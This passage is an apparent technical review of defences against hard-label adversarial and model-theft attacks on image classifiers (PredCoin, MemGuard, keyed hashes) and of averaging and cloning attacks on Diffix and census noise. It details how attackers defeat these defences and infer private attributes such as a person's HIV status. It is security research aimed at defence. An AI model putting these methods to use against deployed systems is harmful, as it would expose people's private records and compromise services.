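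These deviations rarely matter to an ordinary classifier, because a tiny change in the scores changes the label only when the top two are almost tied. But the parity rule makes the label of every flagged query depend on the least reliable digit of a very long sum. If that digit changed between two exact repeats of a query, the uncertainty channel would reopen. Guo and colleagues don't discuss this, and their experiments wouldn't have revealed it if one machine processed all the queries in the same way.

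Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available memory. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) reports that 8-bit integer arithmetic makes a network's results independent of which software routine an ARM processor selects. An operator could compute only the parity sum in integers and leave the rest of the classifier unchanged, but would have to keep enough digits for neighbouring sample points to get different parities.

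### The test on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues tested the parity rule on CIFAR-10 against HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign Flip Attack, each under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. They ran the original attacks and versions that repeat each query k times, and compared the results with those for the coin flip.

| Attack | Norm | Parity rule compared with the coin |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ2 | comparable |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ∞ | comparable |
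| Sign Flip Attack | ℓ∞ | comparable |
| Sign Flip Attack | ℓ2 | apparently weaker |

The paper calls the results "comparable" but shows them only as curves of attack success rate against the permitted size of the change. It has no table of numbers and doesn't state how large the differences are.

They also report that repeating queries failed at every value of k. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the design almost guarantees it. If all k answers agree, the attacker learns nothing beyond the first, so sending every query five times amounts to running the ordinary attack with a fifth of the query budget. The result does suggest that exact repeats agreed on their equipment.

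The comparison without repeats is the informative one, because HopSkipJumpAttack averages hundreds of answers and would have recovered if the parity rule had flipped whole batches together. Its poor results under both norms suggest that the digits did vary between sample points on CIFAR-10. The attack test did not include ImageNet, where the arithmetic is less favourable, though Guo and colleagues did measure the rule's accuracy loss there.

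The paper's wording on Sign Flip Attack under ℓ2 is unclear. It states that the uncertainty-aware attack "performs well" in this setting, but also that the adaptive attacks fail against the countermeasure for all k. The first statement might refer to the coin flip, in which case the two don't conflict. More likely it refers to the parity rule, since the list of settings with comparable protection leaves this one out. The attack would then succeed against the parity rule whether or not queries were repeated, and "fail" would mean only that repeating them added nothing. This setting was also the exception when Guo and colleagues tested an attack that tries to evade the detector.

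They conclude that the gradient estimation in Sign Flip Attack is more effective under ℓ2, but the attack has no such step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues designed it for ℓ∞ and write in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip* that it "does not need to estimate gradients". In each round, the attacker uses one query to test the shrinking step and one to test the sign flips, which at first affect about one entry in a thousand, and keeps each change only if the image is still mislabelled.

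The argument for the parity rule doesn't cover this attack, because no average has to cancel here. False labels still mislead the attacker into keeping bad changes and discarding good ones. If the attacker sends a query only once, a fixed flip should mislead as well as a random one. This fits the ℓ∞ result but doesn't explain the ℓ2 result.

### Attacks that nobody has tried

Guo and colleagues tested only exact repeats of earlier queries. An attacker can also send neighbouring queries, which differ from an earlier query by too little for a person to notice.

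They also did not test an attacker who computes the digit, which requires the weights of the first convolution layer and the exact rounding procedure. Hard-label attackers normally have neither. But Guo and colleagues recommend PredCoin partly because it works with publicly shared models, and they tested the coin version on six of them. A company that adapts a public model to its own task may leave the early layers unchanged, and anyone can then download the weights that determine the flips.

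Once the attacker knows the digit, they reverse φ whenever it is even. This restores the true answer for every flagged query. For the 2.41% of HopSkipJumpAttack's queries that the detector misses, the same rule introduces an error about half the time, which leaves an overall flip rate of about 1.2%. By the formula for flip rates below one half, the attacker would need only about 5% more sample directions than against an undefended classifier. The attacker can't undo a coin flip this way, because its outcome doesn't exist until the query arrives.

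The parity rule also makes successful attacks repeatable. An image inside the flagged band fools the coin-flip system only half the time, but if it gets a wrong label once under the parity rule, it will get that label every time, provided the arithmetic is reproducible. An attacker who needs only one such image can stop there. But resending an image that the system labels correctly no longer helps.

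No one seems to have tested the rule since. The bibliographic database dblp lists the paper by Guo and colleagues only as a 2021 preprint. Fu and colleagues, who also wanted to stop attacks that rely on repeated queries, proposed a similar idea five years later but don't cite PredCoin.

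## Ways to tie the choice to the input

The parity rule is one of many ways to compute a flip bit from the image. In every design below, this bit decides whether a flagged query gets the top-ranked or the second-ranked label. Any rule that always gives the same bit for the same image ensures that exact repeats of a query get the same label. The rules differ in whether an attacker can predict the bit and in how the bit changes from one image to the next.

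| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Do exact repeats agree? | Can the attacker compute the choice? | What must the operator store? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed seed for all inputs | The seed alone | The same bit for every query | Yes, if the generator restarts from the seed each time | Only two cases to try | The seed |
| Public hash of the input | Every value in the image | A random-looking bit that is new for every new image | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
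| Secret-key function of the input | The image and a key | The same, but unpredictable without the key | Yes, until the key changes | No | The key |
| Hash of a rounded input | The image after rounding | One bit shared by all images that round to the same values | Yes | Yes, unless the hash has a secret key | The key, if there is one |
| Table of past answers | The image, as something to look up | A coin toss the first time, the stored result afterwards | Yes, while the entry exists | No | One entry per flagged image |

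A fixed seed is useless for a coin toss, because the system would flip either every flagged query or none. A fixed seed makes more sense in a defence that adds noise to the picture, since the same noise pattern affects different pictures differently. Lucas and colleagues used fixed noise in their deterministic comparison model.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of bits, and the slightest change to the data gives an unrelated string. The last bit is 0 about half the time and is unrelated to the direction in which an attacker moved the image, which the parity rule doesn't guarantee. But if the hash is public, an attacker who knows the rule could compute the bit for each planned query and send only those whose answers the system won't flip.

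The operator also has to decide what counts as the input. Image services usually shrink an uploaded photograph before classifying it. If the hash covers the uploaded file, an attacker can edit the date stored in the file and send it again. The network receives the same picture, but the hash changes, so each edit gives the attacker another coin toss and the repeated-query attack works as before. The hash therefore has to cover the values that enter the network. The parity rule avoids this problem because it starts from the network's first layer.

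### What a secret key guarantees

A secret-key function F takes a key k, such as 128 random bits, and an image x, and returns a bit F_k(x). Cryptographers define its security by comparing it with the last design in the table. Let R be a table that tosses a fair coin the first time it receives an image and returns the same result ever after. A test program D sends images of its choice to either F_k or R, without being told which, and then outputs 0 or 1. The function is secure if, for every program that could run in a realistic time,

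|Pr(D outputs 1 with F_k) − Pr(D outputs 1 with R)| ≤ η,

where η is negligibly small. A key of 16 bytes then does the work of a table of unlimited size. HMAC, a standard way to add a key to an ordinary hash function, is a common choice for this purpose.

As with any deterministic rule, the attacker learns nothing new by submitting exactly the same image again. The key adds a guarantee for different images. Against R, the flips on B different flagged images are independent coin tosses, and the gradient estimate averages to zero as it does with PredCoin's original coin.

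Suppose that some attack did noticeably better against the keyed rule than against R. One could then use that attack as the test program D, give it a copy of the classifier and the detector, and output 1 whenever it succeeded. That program would tell F_k from R, which contradicts the definition. So

success against the keyed rule ≤ success against a fresh coin without exact repeats + η.

This is a standard argument in cryptography, though nobody appears to have applied it to PredCoin or tested the result. By the same argument, the keyed rule is only as strong as the coin was against attackers who never repeated a query. PredCoin's weak result against HopSkipJumpAttack on CIFAR-10, for instance, would stay about the same. Neighbouring queries also get independent bits, so an attacker can compare the answers to neighbouring queries instead of repeated ones.

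The operator shouldn't change the key often. If it changes every night, an attacker can send the same image once a day and get a new random choice each time. After five days, the attacker would have learned as much as from five repeats against the coin.

### Why the parity rule has no such guarantee

The parity rule uses the weights of the first convolution layer in place of a key. They are a poor substitute even when the company keeps them secret, because an attacker can exploit a pattern in the rule without knowing the weights.

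As a filter slides over the image one pixel at a time, each of its weights passes over every pixel away from the edges exactly once, so all such pixels of the same colour count equally in the sum of the outputs. In the toy case with a 2-by-2 filter, only the centre pixel was far enough from the edge, and it counted 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.8 times. Apart from the edges, the sum depends only on the total amount of red, green and blue in the picture.

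An attacker can therefore change the picture without changing the digit, by raising one red value and lowering another by the same amount. To estimate a gradient, they would pick random directions that leave the edge pixels alone and whose red, green and blue entries each add up to zero. Every query in the batch then has the same sum as the starting point, so the system flips either all the flagged answers or none. The gradient signal stays intact, as it does when the digit is too coarse. With 3-by-3 filters on CIFAR-10, 2,700 of the 3,072 colour values are away from the edges, so the restriction does little to hinder the attack.

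This attack follows from the arithmetic, but no published experiment seems to have tested it. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, the pixels fall into four groups. Pixels in the same group have equal weight, so the attacker can balance the changes within each group. A non-linear activation before the addition would break the pattern. Rounding errors might also break it, since the sums in a batch are equal only up to rounding, but exact repeats of an input might then get different choices, a trade-off that a secret-key function doesn't face.

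### MemGuard's one-time randomness

Before PredCoin, *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) used a random draw that stays the same for the same input. It defends against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on, so the attacker feeds the model's confidence scores into a second classifier, which guesses "member" or "non-member".

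MemGuard changes the scores but keeps the top label. The defender trains its own guessing classifier g, where g(s) is the estimated probability that a record with scores s is a member. For each query, MemGuard looks for a small change r that brings g(s + r) to 0.5, so that the classifier can only guess. It then reports s + r with probability p and the true scores s otherwise. If b is the average distortion that the operator accepts, and d is the sum of the absolute differences between s and s + r, then p = b/d, or 1 if b is larger than d. (If r brings g no closer to 0.5, p is 0.)

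With a fresh draw for each query, an attacker could recover the true scores by counting. Suppose an attacker submits one record 100 times and gets one set of scores 28 times and another 72 times, where one set is true and the other altered. The attacker can measure the distance d between the sets without knowing which is true, then divide the known budget b by d to get p, the probability of alteration. If p is 0.3, the set that came up 28 times must be the altered one. Counting fails only when p is 1/2, because the two sets are then equally likely, which is also why a majority vote fails against PredCoin's coin.

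Jia and colleagues' answer, which they call one-time randomness, has four steps:

1. Round each value in the record.
2. Compute a hash of the rounded record.
3. Use the hash as the seed of a pseudorandom number generator, and draw a number p′ between 0 and 1.
4. If p′ is less than p, report the altered scores. Otherwise, report the true ones.

The same record always gives the same p′, so the attacker sees only one of the two sets of scores for that record. The rounding is meant to stop an attacker from getting a new draw by changing the record slightly.

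Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the hash function and the generator and can therefore compute p′. They consider this harmless because the attacker no longer knows p. Calculating p requires the distance between the two sets of scores, and the attacker now has only one set. The attacker therefore can't tell whether p′ is less than p.

That argument is only partly right, because p′ still affects how likely it is that the reported scores were altered. If the attacker considers all values of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, that probability is 1 − p′. For a record with p′ = 0.95, it is only 5%, so the attacker can treat the scores as true. Neither of the two adaptive attacks in the MemGuard paper uses p′. Adding a secret key to the hash would stop the attacker from computing p′, with almost no overhead. For PredCoin, the argument fails completely, because the flip rate is 1/2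 for every flagged query and an attacker who can compute the draw knows whether the answer was flipped.

Rounding has no effect on yes-or-no features, which make up the records in two of the three datasets that Jia and colleagues used (446 features per record in one, 6,170 in the other). An attacker can so get a new draw by switching a single feature, which will often leave the model's scores almost unchanged.

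Rounding can also be too coarse for PredCoin, which needs different flips for sample points that lie very close together. Points that round to the same image share one flip. If an attacker moves a distance δ in a random direction, the average number of colour values that cross a rounding edge is about δ√(2d/π) divided by the rounding step, where d is now the number of colour values. HopSkipJumpAttack uses δ ≈ 0.0003 for a CIFAR-10 image at distance 1. The table gives the share of samples that then get the same flip as the boundary point. These samples keep their part of the gradient signal, possibly reversed. The calculation is untested and assumes that the values fall at random between the rounding edges.

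| Rounding step | Share of samples with the same flip as the boundary point |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 24% |
| 1/255 (one step in an ordinary image file) | 2.5% |

So the coarse rounding that would stop an attacker from comparing neighbours also brings back most of the gradient.

### Letting a hash pick the model

*Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models* (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2021) uses an input-keyed choice against model theft, in which a thief sends many images to a service and trains a clone on the answers. The defence has five models, and a hash H of the image x selects model number 1 + (H(x) mod 5) to answer. The models are trained to agree on the kind of image the service is for and to disagree on other images. A thief who lacks the original training data has to use other images, and gets inconsistent answers because the model that responds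 varies from image to image.

They rejected ordinary cryptographic hashes because a thief could send slightly altered copies of an image, reach all five models and average their answers. Their hash is a small neural network trained on a secret, unrelated task, such as reading house numbers. Its predicted class and confidence combine to give one of 20 hash values, which usually stays the same when someone rotates, shifts or recolours the image. The hash is secret, but its output is predictable for similar images, so it isn't a secret-key function as defined above. In PredCoin, it would give nearly every sample in a batch the same flip.

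The next table gives the accuracy of clones trained with KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the service with images from another dataset. The thief had 50,000 queries, but needed five times as many for the averaging attack, which sends five altered copies of each image.

| Dataset | Single model | Ensemble | Ensemble, averaging attack | Single model, labels only | Ensemble, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
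| MNIST | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% | 61.2% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% | 28.6% | 15.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% | 28.5% | 24.7% |
| Flowers-17 | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% | 56.3% | 28.7% |

The ensemble lowered the clone's accuracy by up to 39.7 points, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than half a point on every dataset. Clones made by two other attacks, which start from a few genuine training images, lost much less accuracy. The averaging attack undid over half of the protection on MNIST and Flowers-17 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100, although Kariyappa and colleagues describe the defence as effective against it. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) write in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* that a thief who adapts the queries can make such defences ineffective, but they cite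 a 2020 analysis that predates the ensemble's publication.

Most of the protection comes from training the models to disagree, because choosing a model based on the input helps only to the extent that the models differ. When Kariyappa and colleagues used the hash to choose among five ordinary models instead, the clone's accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points on four of the datasets. On Flowers-17 it fell by 15 points, compared with almost 40 for the ensemble trained to disagree.

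A secret can also be built into the model during training, leaving no choice to make at query time. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (Shi, Hsu and Bishop, 2019) trains M small classifiers, each of which learns to separate a random half of the classes from the rest, such as cats, trucks and ships from everything else. Each class has a secret codeword of M plus and minus signs, which record its side in each split. To label an image, the system collects the M answers and picks the class with the nearest codeword. It declines to answer if the fraction of matching signs is below 1 − r.

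The secret splits act as a key, and repeating an input exactly gives the same result because nothing changes after training. With M = 100 and r = 0.1, two codewords differ in about 50 places on average. An attacker has to change an image so that the classifiers' output moves from within 9 places of one codeword to within 9 places of another. For codewords 50 places apart, this means fooling at least 32 of the 100 classifiers without knowing what any of them separates.

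Shi and colleagues prove that the ensemble is hard to attack if a single random classifier is, and their experiments on CIFAR-10 support that assumption. The proof covers an attacker who submits all queries in one round, before seeing any answers. They also tested ten rounds. HopSkipJumpAttack uses earlier answers to choose its queries throughout the attack, and they state that they don't cover attacks of this kind. The guarantee improves with the number of classes. With ten classes, an attacker who knows the original and target classes faces only 2⁸ = 256 possible splits for each classifier that separates the two, which is very few for a cryptographic secret.

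### Remembering past answers

A defence can store its past answers in a table and return the same answer when a query is repeated, which requires memory but no special function. Forough and Haddadi (2025), in *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, mention this as a possible remedy for a weakness in DynaNoise, a defence that adds more noise to a model's scores when the model is less certain. They acknowledge that an attacker could repeat a query and average the noise away, because DynaNoise draws fresh noise each time. Their threat model therefore assumes that repeated queries are rare or forbidden, and they leave the problem outside the scope of their work.

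They also list MemGuard among the defences that an attacker can weaken with "repeated or highly similar queries". One-time randomness stops repeated queries from working, because every repeat returns the same scores, but similar queries may still work.

*Sampling Attacks* (Rahimian, Orekondy and Fritz, 2020) adds noise to a model's raw scores to achieve differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can reveal about any one training record. In its formula, the noise needed for a fixed level of privacy grows in proportion to the number of queries, so ten fresh answers to the same query would need ten times as much noise as one. Returning a stored answer reveals nothing new, so repeats would no longer count towards the number of queries.

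The memory needs little space. A 32-byte hash identifies an image and one more byte can hold the label, so a million flagged queries a day would fill about 12 gigabytes a year. Keeping the table consistent is harder. If two copies of an image reach different servers at the same moment, each may get its own coin toss. If the system deletes old entries to save space, an attacker can wait for an image's entry to be deleted, or force it out by flooding the table with other flagged images, and then resend the image to get a new coin toss.

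The table also breaks PredCoin's rule that the defender sees only the current query. But unlike stateful detection, it doesn't depend on who sent the earlier query, so spreading queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker.

### When the hardware makes repeats disagree

Every design except a stored label recomputes something when a query is repeated, and the result may differ because floating-point sums depend on the order of the additions, as the parity rule showed. Researchers learned much more in 2025 and 2026 about when that order changes.

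When one machine gives different answers to the same request, the cause is often other customers' requests, because the number of requests in a batch determines how the processor splits up its sums. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab as saying that varying server load is the main reason language models give different answers to identical requests, and that it affects ordinary processors as well as graphics processors (GPUs).

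Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, separated the causes of variation between runs in tests of six image generators. When they repeated a run with the same batch on the same GPU, every image was identical to the last bit. When they ran the same prompt alone and then in a batch, most models produced different images. Emu3.5's images matched on none of 100 prompts. Changing the GPU type had an effect of similar size. An image generator feeds its results back into itself many times, which magnifies small differences, so a classifier that runs once should vary much less.

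Integer formats didn't always help. With 8-bit integers, Emu3.5 still matched on none of 100 prompts, while another model, HiDream-O1, matched on all of them. Only the stored weights were integers in these tests. To be safe, an operator has to do the additions in integers too.

Getting the same results on different types of GPU is harder. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device normally gives repeatable results, but two generations of hardware may use different routines, and their matrix units round intermediate results in different, undocumented ways.

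An attacker may even be able to cause the variation. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*, studied programs that add numbers in whatever order the processor's parallel parts finish. They ran a simple classifier 1,000 times on one fixed input whose score should have been exactly zero, and it varied by up to 0.9 billionths either way. That was enough to change the label of inputs extremely close to the decision boundary. They then ran a second program, tuned to disturb the order, on the same GPU and got the label they wanted for such inputs at least 82.7% of the time. Customers of a cloud service sometimes share a GPU, so such an attack is conceivable in practice, though the affected inputs are very rare.

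The risk from floating-point error depends on the design. Under the parity rule, every flagged query is at risk. A hash or a secret-key function works on the bits of the image with whole-number operations, so it gives the same result on every machine that decodes and resizes the image identically. Whether the detector's output reaches the threshold γ and which label ranks first still depend on floating-point arithmetic, but a tiny error matters there only when the output is very close to γ or the top two labels are nearly tied. If errors moved the detector's output by at most 0.00001, and outputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one query in 50,000 would be close enough to γ to be at risk.

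Operators can remove the remaining variation, but doing so lowers throughput. Thinking Machines Lab wrote routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a language model but cut the number of requests served by about 61.5%, and that another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. In tests described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable results slowed its whole batch, and throughput fell by 56%.

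*CoRun* (2026) describes a cheaper method. Most standard routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch shape stays the same, so the system can pad incomplete batches to a fixed shape. These costs were all measured on language models, and image classifiers need much less computation. An operator who pads every batch to one size and uses one type of GPU would probably get repeatable labels for little extra money. Storing the final label, instead of only the coin toss, gives repeated inputs the same label even after the hardware changes.

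## What neighbouring queries still reveal

With an input-keyed choice, an attacker learns nothing more by resending the same image, but can still send images that differ from it imperceptibly. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing one value by one level gives up to 6,144 neighbouring queries, and changing two values by one level each gives up to almost 19 million.

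What these neighbours reveal depends on how often the system flips a flagged answer and how quickly the decision to flip changes from one image to the next. The next three subsections work through the possible cases by reasoning from the definitions. Nobody appears to have tested the conclusions on a real classifier.

### Flipping fewer than half of the answers

Suppose each image has its own flip, as with a secret-key function, and the flip rate ε is below 1/2. Gradient estimation already uses a different image for each direction, so the flips are independent whether they come from a coin or a key. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' formula for the number of queries therefore applies unchanged.

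Repeats never helped with this step anyway. Suppose an attacker faces a coin and sends each direction k times instead of using new directions. To get an equally accurate gradient, the attacker must multiply the total number of queries by

k(1 − 2ε)² + 4ε(1 − ε).

This ratio equals 1 when k = 1 and grows with k. To reach the same accuracy at a flip rate of 10%, an attacker who sends every direction five times needs 3.56 times as many queries in total as one who sends each direction once. So the input-keyed rule only removes the option of repeating queries to reduce noise, which a careful attacker wouldn't use here.

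Repeating queries helped with the binary search, where one false answer can ruin the result, but an attacker can query neighbouring inputs instead. At a flip rate of 10%, the majority answer from nine neighbours is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. An 18-step search then takes 162 queries and goes wrong less than 2% of the time.

### Flipping exactly half

At a flip rate of exactly 1/2, voting among neighbours fails just as voting among repeats did, so the answers don't show which side of the decision boundary the images are on.

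Neighbouring queries still reveal that the detector flagged them. Away from the boundary, close neighbours all get the same label, so mixed labels show that the queries fall in the flagged band, just as disagreement between repeated queries did when the choice was random. The chance that k flagged neighbours all get the same label is (1/2)^(k−1), the same as for k repeats.

An attacker can exploit the band with fewer queries than the repeated-query attack of Guo and colleagues needs. At the band's edge on the original image's side, the answers go from always being the original label just outside the band to being wrong half the time just inside it. If +1 stands for a wrong label and −1 for the original one, the average answer rises from −1 to 0 across this edge. It rises from −1 to +1 across the boundary of an undefended classifier, so the useful signal at the band's edge is half as strong.

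HopSkipJumpAttack subtracts the batch average from each answer. Here that average is −1/2, which leaves values of −1/2 and 3/2. Their mean square is 3/4, where an undefended classifier would give 1. The number of directions needed therefore grows by a factor of

(3/4) / (1/2)² = 3.

Sending 300 directions once each is as useful to the attacker as sending 100 against an undefended classifier. The attacker needs groups of neighbours only to find the edge. Querying ten neighbours at each point of the binary search misses a flagged point about 0.1% of the time, and the attacker can move on at the first wrong label. If half of the 18 points lie inside the band, the search takes about 108 queries. With the 300 directions, the first round takes about 408 queries, compared with 118 against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier.

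The standard attack wouldn't find the edge by itself, because its binary search can stop anywhere in the band where a flip sends it in the wrong direction. That may be why HopSkipJumpAttack did poorly against both the coin and the parity rule in the published tests.

### Flipping neighbours together

A defender could try to hide the band by giving close neighbours the same flip, which is similar to what MemGuard's rounding does. This would divide the space of images into cells, with every image in a cell sharing one flip.

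If a cell is wider than the attacker's sampling distance, the whole batch shares that flip. Let s be −1 if the system flips the answers in this cell and +1 if it doesn't. The attacker's average becomes

(1/B) Σ sφ(x_t + δu_b)u_b = s × (1/B) Σ φ(x_t + δu_b)u_b.

This is either the correct direction or its exact opposite. The attacker can take a large step each way and see which one leads to a wrong label. This takes one extra query per round.

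The attacker often doesn't need even that query. The line from the original image crosses the boundary from the original label to a wrong one, so the correct arrow must point away from the original image. If the estimate points towards that image, the attacker reverses it. With 100 directions on CIFAR-10, this works reliably unless the line meets the boundary at a very shallow angle.

Cells do create one obstacle, because the reported label inside the flagged band also changes at the wall between two cells with opposite flips. A binary search can stop at such a wall, and the arrow estimated there is perpendicular to the wall, which is unrelated to the classifier.

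If the cells come from rounding, though, the attacker can recognise the mistake, because each wall is where one colour value crosses a rounding edge. With 100 directions, that value's entry in the estimated arrow would be about eight times as large as a typical entry. The attacker can then move the value away from the edge and search again.

### Why no cell size solves both problems

By querying neighbouring inputs, an attacker can find the flagged band if the cells are small, or the gradient if they are large. An intermediate cell size doesn't help, because the attacker chooses how far apart to sample.

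| Size of the cells | What the attacker can use | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| One image per cell | Mixed answers that locate the band | About 3.5 times as many queries in the first round |
| Narrower than the usual sampling distance | Samples placed closer together, so that they share a cell | About one query per round for each halving of the distance |
| Wider than the sampling distance | A batch that shares one flip | At most one query per round, unless the search stops at a wall |

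When cells have a rounding step of 1/255, only 2.5% of samples at the usual distance for a CIFAR-10 image share the boundary point's flip. When that distance is halved seven times, about 97% do, so the attacker needs roughly seven more binary-search queries to place the starting point precisely enough.

The operator can block this by accepting only ordinary 8-bit images and giving every distinct image its own flip. The attacker then can't send finer neighbours and has to work at the edge of the band. A fast-changing flip is therefore the better choice, provided the flip rate is exactly 1/2.

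The parity rule is worse than either kind of cell because the attacker can choose how the flip behaves. Changes that cancel within each colour leave the digit unchanged, so the attacker can hold the flip constant while estimating gradients. The attacker needs new digits to search for the band, and can usually get one by changing a single colour value.

### When the attacker can compute the flips

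An attacker who knows the parity rule's weights can reverse the flipped answers, but will get a few wrong where the detector missed a query. With any rule the attacker can compute, they can avoid these errors by not sending images whose answers would be flipped if the detector flagged them. The remaining images all get true answers, whether or not they are flagged.

If the hash is public, the attacker can compute it for each planned image and discard about half of them before querying, which takes about two hashes per query sent. The hash is unrelated to the sampling directions, so discarding images doesn't distort the gradient. The attack then needs the same number of queries as it would without the defence.

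The defence can even make such an attacker's job easier. On the original image's side of the boundary, the classifier labels images correctly, but the system returns a wrong label for about half of the flagged ones. The attacker can look for a neighbour whose label the system will flip, without sending any queries. That image is closer to the original than any image along the same line that fools the undefended classifier.

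Secrecy protects the parity rule only weakly. Apart from the edge pixels, its digit depends on just three colour totals. Near the outer edge of the band, the attacker knows the true label, so each answer reveals whether the system flipped it. Unlike a secret-key function, the parity rule produces stripes with a measurable width. The attacker could probably measure it by raising the red values in tiny equal steps and noting where the answers change, then do the same for green and blue.

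### Wrong answers that last

An attacker without the key can still find a flipped image by trial. Each new neighbour that is inside the band and on the original's side has an even chance of getting a wrong label, so the attacker needs two queries on average to find an image that gets the wrong label every time.

This matters most when a service checks an image more than once. If a photo-sharing site rescans a banned picture ten times and decides each scan by a fair coin flip, the picture has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing every time. Under an input-keyed rule, a picture that passes once passes all ten times. The attacker can also share the file, and it will pass when others upload it.

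The wrong answer is reliable only while the input stays exactly the same. If the site recompresses or resizes the picture, the network receives new values, and a rule that varies quickly with its input produces a new choice. Changing the secret key has the same effect. An attacker who expects either can change the image more, moving it past the band to where the classifier itself gets it wrong.

### Sticky noise in the Diffix database system

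Database designers have tried a similar idea, and others have attacked it. Diffix, developed by the startup Aircloak and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, lets analysts ask any number of counting questions about personal records, such as how many men aged 37 live in a certain postcode. It adds noise to each count. Fresh noise would average out over repeated questions, so Diffix computes the noise from the question and the data. The same question always gets the same noise, which the designers call "sticky".

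Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, set out the formula. For a question Q with h conditions C₁, …, C_h, the reply is

true count + Σ static[C_i] + Σ dynamic_Q[C_i].

Each noise term comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The static term depends on the text of the condition and a secret value called the salt. The dynamic term also depends on exactly which people the question counts. Three conditions give six terms, so the total noise has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4. According to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes an early version, static noise defends against averaging, and dynamic noise defends against attackers who subtract one answer from another.

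Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only 37-year-old in his postcode and wants to know whether he has HIV. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have HIV, then asks the same about everyone who isn't 37. If Bob has HIV, both questions count the same people. If he doesn't, the first counts one more. The noise added to each reply hides a difference of one, but it also depends on who is counted, so most of it cancels when both questions count the same people. With k known attributes, the difference between the two replies has variance 2 if Bob has HIV and 2k + 2 if he doesn't, which is 12 for five attributes.

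To get more samples, Gadotti and colleagues add conditions that exclude nobody but bring new noise, such as "age is not 15" in a question about people aged 23. If Bob has HIV, the added noise cancels too, so the difference stays the same whichever condition they add; otherwise it varies. The attacker can therefore infer whether Bob has HIV by checking whether the difference changes between neighbouring questions. A hard-label attacker would locate the flagged band in much the same way.

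They call this the cloning attack and tested it on four datasets with ten added conditions. It correctly inferred the secret for 91.3% to 97.1% of the people it identified as vulnerable. It took a median of 304 queries per person, mostly to search for a usable set of attributes. An optimised version needed at most 32 queries and was right 91.7% of the time, but it covered only 55.4% of people. The Diffix team had objected that the assumptions behind an earlier attack by the same group rarely held in practice. The cloning attack checks whether its own assumptions hold.

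Filtering out the added conditions is difficult because Diffix would have to evaluate each question with and without every condition. A filter that removed "age is not 15" would also reveal that the database contains nobody of that age.

The designers eventually removed analysts' ability to write conditions, which had made these questions possible. The new version, presented in *Diffix Elm* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2022), still lets analysts group records but blocks the cloning attack. It also removes some neighbouring queries individually. For instance, rounding whole-number ages to the nearest 1 changes nothing, so Diffix Elm ignores that instruction when it computes the noise.

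Some neighbouring queries still select the same people. For example, if a column contains only "Married", "Single" and "Divorced", an analyst can group people by the first letter, the first two or the first three and get the same groups, but one of the two noise layers changes each time. Francis and colleagues calculate that about 25 such queries average out a layer with standard deviation 1.0, leaving an error below 0.5 in 99% of cases. The other layer depends on the people in the group and stays the same, so the total noise only falls from 1.5 to just over 1.0, and this attack alone doesn't recover the true count.

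That second layer works because two questions about the same people have the same true answer, and the system can check whether the people are the same. A classifier can only use its own label to check whether two neighbouring images lie on the same side of the boundary, and a flip that depended on that label would reveal it. An image service also cannot rule out neighbouring queries by restricting what people ask, since every picture is a valid query.

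Francis and colleagues also discuss when to change the salt. If it stays fixed while the data changes, a different reply to a repeated question shows that someone's record has changed. If it changes with every update, an analyst can average out the noise over many updates for records that stayed the same, and this second problem also applies to a classifier's secret key.

### Averaging in census tables

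The Australian Bureau of Statistics offers census data through an online tool called TableBuilder. The tool adds a small whole number from a fixed range to each count and reports very small counts as zero. Two questions that count exactly the same people get the same noise, so rewording a question alone reveals nothing more. This is stricter than keying the noise to the question.

*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) shows how an attacker can avoid getting the same noise each time by asking different questions whose answers add up to the same number. To find how many people live in four suburbs, the attacker splits the suburbs into two groups, asks for each group's total and adds the replies. Four suburbs can be split in seven ways, and each split gives the true total plus two new noise values. Twelve suburbs can be split in 2,047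 ways. With enough splits, the average is within half a person of the true total, so rounding gives the exact number. To find the count for one suburb, the attacker computes the total with and without it and subtracts.

They ran the attack on the bureau's noise algorithm using an artificial dataset instead of the real census, for ethical reasons. With noise of up to 2 either way, 400 queries per count recovered all 107 counts, including six that the system had reported as zero because they were small. They also tried to recover the number of people of each age in an extract from the 1994 US census. The next table gives the share of 111 counts they got exactly right, averaged over 100 runs.

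| Largest noise value | 100 queries per count | 200 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
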